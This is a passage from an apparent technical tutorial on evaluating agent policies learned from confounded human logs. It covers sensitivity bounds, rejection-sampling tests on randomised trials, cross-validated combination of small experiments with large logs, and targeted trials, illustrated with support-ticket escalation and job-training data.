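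Recording what people intend to do can also help. Gasse and colleagues describe a 2015 method in which the learner, before acting, asks what the expert would do. Suppose support staff note which tickets they would escalate to senior engineers, and each ticket is then escalated or kept according to a coin flip. Among tickets they would escalate, 80% are hard, and escalation raises the solution rate from 42% to 59%. Among those they would keep, it raises the rate from 78% to 86%. An agent that can't detect difficulty could use these notes to escalate the tickets that benefit most.

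To measure overlap, the developer multiplies the ratios π/b along each record, as in importance weighting, and calculates the effective number of records:

n = (Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is a record's weight. If 100 records have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective number is only about 4. The developer should also look at where the policy first does something that people rarely or never did. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found that a simple measure of how much a policy's actions differ from the recorded ones was a reasonably good way to choose policies across many simulated tasks.

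A placebo test for the support log could use the length of the customer's first message. Suppose these messages average 200 words for hard tickets and 100 for easy ones. If the log omits difficulty, escalation appears to lengthen the average message from 120 words to 180, even though the customer sent it before the escalation. Staff must have been responding to something related to length. The developer could adjust for length and test again with another earlier event, such as how often staff had solved the customer's past tickets. For longer tasks, the developer can test each action against events from the step before. As with job training, a failed test means that the log alone can't justify the policy, but the policy may still be good.

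Comparing groups can reveal the same problem. Suppose a second support team gets the same mix of tickets but escalates 60% of the hard ones and 40% of the easy ones. Without the difficulty column, escalation appears to raise this team's solution rate by 2 points and lower the first team's by 19. With 1,000 tickets per team, chance can't plausibly explain the gap. Matching estimates would be weaker evidence that the problem is absent, because both teams might choose which tickets to escalate in the same way.

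Next, the developer calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the decision. Imbens did this for the job-training data in *Sensitivity to Exogeneity Assumptions in Program Evaluation* (2003). He calculated how strongly a hidden yes-or-no trait would have to affect both enrolment and earnings to move the estimated effect by $1,000. For trainees and PSID men, it was enough for the trait to explain 25% of the otherwise unexplained variation in enrolment and 2% of that in earnings. Earnings in 1975 explained 48% and 10%, so a hidden trait of the required strength was plausible.

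In the experiment, the trait would have needed similar strength (20% and 2%), but all the earlier earnings variables together explained only about 1% of each. The required strength is therefore hard to interpret until the analyst compares it with the strength of recorded variables. When Imbens kept only men who had earned less than $5,000 in both 1974 and 1975, the trait would have had to be much stronger than 1975 earnings to move the PSID estimate that far.

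When the ticket log omits difficulty, the bounds given earlier show that always escalating could be as good as never escalating if a hidden factor moved the probability of escalation by just 7 percentage points. If the weekday alone moves it by 10, the developer shouldn't rely on the log to rank the two policies. The analysis should compare the policies the developer is choosing between. The Windows experiment showed that an estimate can be far from zero and still be badly biased.

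### Tests with a known answer

A developer can also test the method itself on data from a randomised trial, after deliberately adding confounding. Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen (2020), in *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose a recorded variable that is related to the outcome, such as ticket difficulty.
2. For each case, draw an action at random with a probability that depends on this variable, such as an 80% chance of escalation for hard tickets and 20% for easy ones.
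3. Keep the case if it really received that action, and discard it otherwise.
4. Apply the method to the remaining cases and compare its estimate with the full trial's.

If the trial used a fair coin, about half of the cases remain, and they look like a log of staff who mostly escalate hard tickets. The developer can then delete the difficulty column and see whether the checks detect the problem.

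*RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation* (Keith, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) proves that this procedure can make the correct answer impossible to recover when the trial's groups are unequal in size. Suppose the trial escalated 20% of tickets, regardless of difficulty. The procedure then keeps 32% of the hard tickets and 68% of the easy ones. Even a perfect method would estimate the effect of escalation at 9.8 points instead of 12.5, because the sample contains too many easy tickets.

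Their correction is to keep each case with probability

P*(x | z) / (P(x) × M),

where P*(x | z) is the desired probability of action x for cases with characteristics z, P(x) is its probability in the trial, and M is the largest value of P*(x | z) / P(x). In the example, M is 4, and the correction keeps a quarter of the tickets at each level of difficulty. Keith and colleagues also released a trial with about 70,000 records in which the variables to adjust for are text, as they often would be in an agent's log.

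Gentzel and colleagues tested seven methods on 37 data sets. Most methods performed about equally well on data from real trials, but their performance differed much more on data with artificial outcomes. A method that performs best on artificial outcomes may therefore have no advantage on real records.

Developers of advertising and recommendation systems have long tested policies by showing items at random, then keeping only the cases in which the random choice matched the policy's. This leaves few records for long tasks, because every choice in the sequence must match. Passing a test in which the confounder is recorded shows only that the method can correct for what the log contains.

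### Correcting a large log with a small experiment

An experiment on real cases can reveal bias that no check on the log would find, but if its results are simply added to the log, the combined estimate can still be biased. Suppose the support company escalates 200 of 400 new tickets, chosen by coin flip, and solves 72.5% of those and 60% of the others. If it pools these tickets with the 1,000 in the log, escalation still appears to lower the solution rate by 10 points.

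Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Validated Causal Inference*, let the experiment determine how much weight the log deserves. In the simplest version, the combined estimate is

(1 − λ) × experimental estimate + λ × log estimate,

and the method chooses λ in four steps:

1. Divide the experiment into several parts, such as five.
2. For a given λ between 0 and 1, combine the log with four of the parts.
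3. Square the difference between this combined estimate and the estimate from the fifth part. Repeat with each part left out in turn, and average the results.
4. Choose the λ with the smallest average, then combine the log with the whole experiment.

λ is the log's weight in the combined estimate. If the log is badly biased, giving it substantial weight makes the estimate match the held-out data poorly, so λ ends up near zero. When there are recorded variables to adjust for, λ instead sets the balance between matching the experiment and fitting the log.

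Yang and colleagues tried this on the 1974-earnings sample of male trainees. The estimated effects on annual earnings, in dollars, were:

| Variables adjusted for | Experiment alone | PSID men as controls | Experiment and PSID | CPS men as controls | Experiment and CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,794 | −15,205 | 1,761 | −8,498 | 1,740 |
| 1975 earnings | 1,750 | −582 | 1,511 | −78 | 1,465 |
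| All recorded variables | 1,671 | 4 | 1,282 | 1,066 | 1,162 |

The method gave almost no weight to the surveys when their estimates were absurd. When the bias was smaller, the surveys lowered the combined estimate by between $239 and $509. The experimental estimate has a standard error of about $660, so the experiment is too small to detect such a bias reliably. Adding the survey data also improved precision very little. In artificial data modelled on these samples, where Yang and colleagues knew the true effect, the combination had a smaller typical error than the experiment alone in only one of six cases ($617 compared with $647).

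Their theory guarantees that, however biased the log is, the expected squared error falls at least in proportion to the size of the experiment. Adding the log can still make the estimate worse. In their simulations, it reduced the squared error by 10% to 35% when the log's bias was about 0.8 times the experiment's standard error, but multiplied it by 1.2 to 1.8 when the bias was twice the standard error. The 400-ticket trial has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so adding a log with a bias of 10 points would probably increase the error.

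Gasse and colleagues' method, designed for agents, fits a single model with a hidden variable to both the human log and the agent's own trials. The hidden variable can influence what happens in both, but can influence the choice of action only in the human log. The model then predicts the effects of the agent's actions by averaging over the hidden variable.

They prove that the method gives the correct answer given enough data of both kinds, provided the hidden variable can take at least as many values as the real hidden state. With an unlimited log but few trials, its predictions stay within limits set by the log. For a single action, these are

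P(x) × P(y | x) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x) × P(y | x) + 1 − P(x),

with the probabilities on each side taken from the log. This is Manski's range again. For a sequence of actions, the limits use products over the steps.

In the door example, suppose the person who can see the light presses button A 90% of the time when the light is red and 40% of the time when it is green. A log of many such presses shows that A would open the door between 54% and 84% of the time for the colour-blind learner, and B between 24% and 94%. The learner then tries each button ten times and, by chance, each opens the door five times. These trials give it no reason to prefer either button, but the log shows that A's success rate must be at least 54%. The learner therefore raises its estimate for A from 50% to 54%, leaves its estimate for B at 50%, and correctly prefers A.

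Gasse and colleagues tested the method on this problem and on a slightly harder one with up to 50 steps. With 512 human records, the method needed fewer trials to make accurate predictions than a learner without the records or one that pooled them with its own trials. Both are toy problems, and fitting a model with hidden variables to office work or driving would be far harder.

### When trials are dangerous or expensive

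The company needs far fewer tickets if it experiments only where two policies disagree. Suppose one policy solves 70% of tickets and another solves 71%. An ordinary trial would need around 33,000 tickets for each policy to detect this difference reliably. But if the policies take the same action on 95% of tickets, the whole difference comes from the other 5%, where their success rates differ by 20 percentage points. It would be enough to choose between the two policies by coin flip on about 170 of those tickets, which the company would find among about 3,400 tickets overall. If a task has several steps, the coin flip can decide which policy handles the rest of the task from the first disagreement.

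Trials can also start with actions that are easy to undo, or with cases where experts already disagree. Doctors often differ about doses for sepsis, so a trial could compare only doses that the patient's own doctor considers acceptable. If people may overrule the random assignment, the analyst should compare cases by the action assigned. Comparing them by the action taken would mix its effect with people's unrecorded reasons for choosing it.

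Before any trial, the agent can suggest actions while people still make the decisions. This can expose obvious mistakes and show how often the agent would act differently from people, but it doesn't show what would have happened if they had followed its suggestions. A simulator can show that if it reproduces the effects of actions correctly, but one built from the same log may have the same confounding.

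If no trial is acceptable, the developer can still use the bounds described earlier, assuming a defensible limit on hidden influence. A new policy is worth considering if even the low end of its estimated range is better than what people achieve now. Otherwise, it is safer to leave the decision with people or, if the agent can see what they see, to have it copy them.
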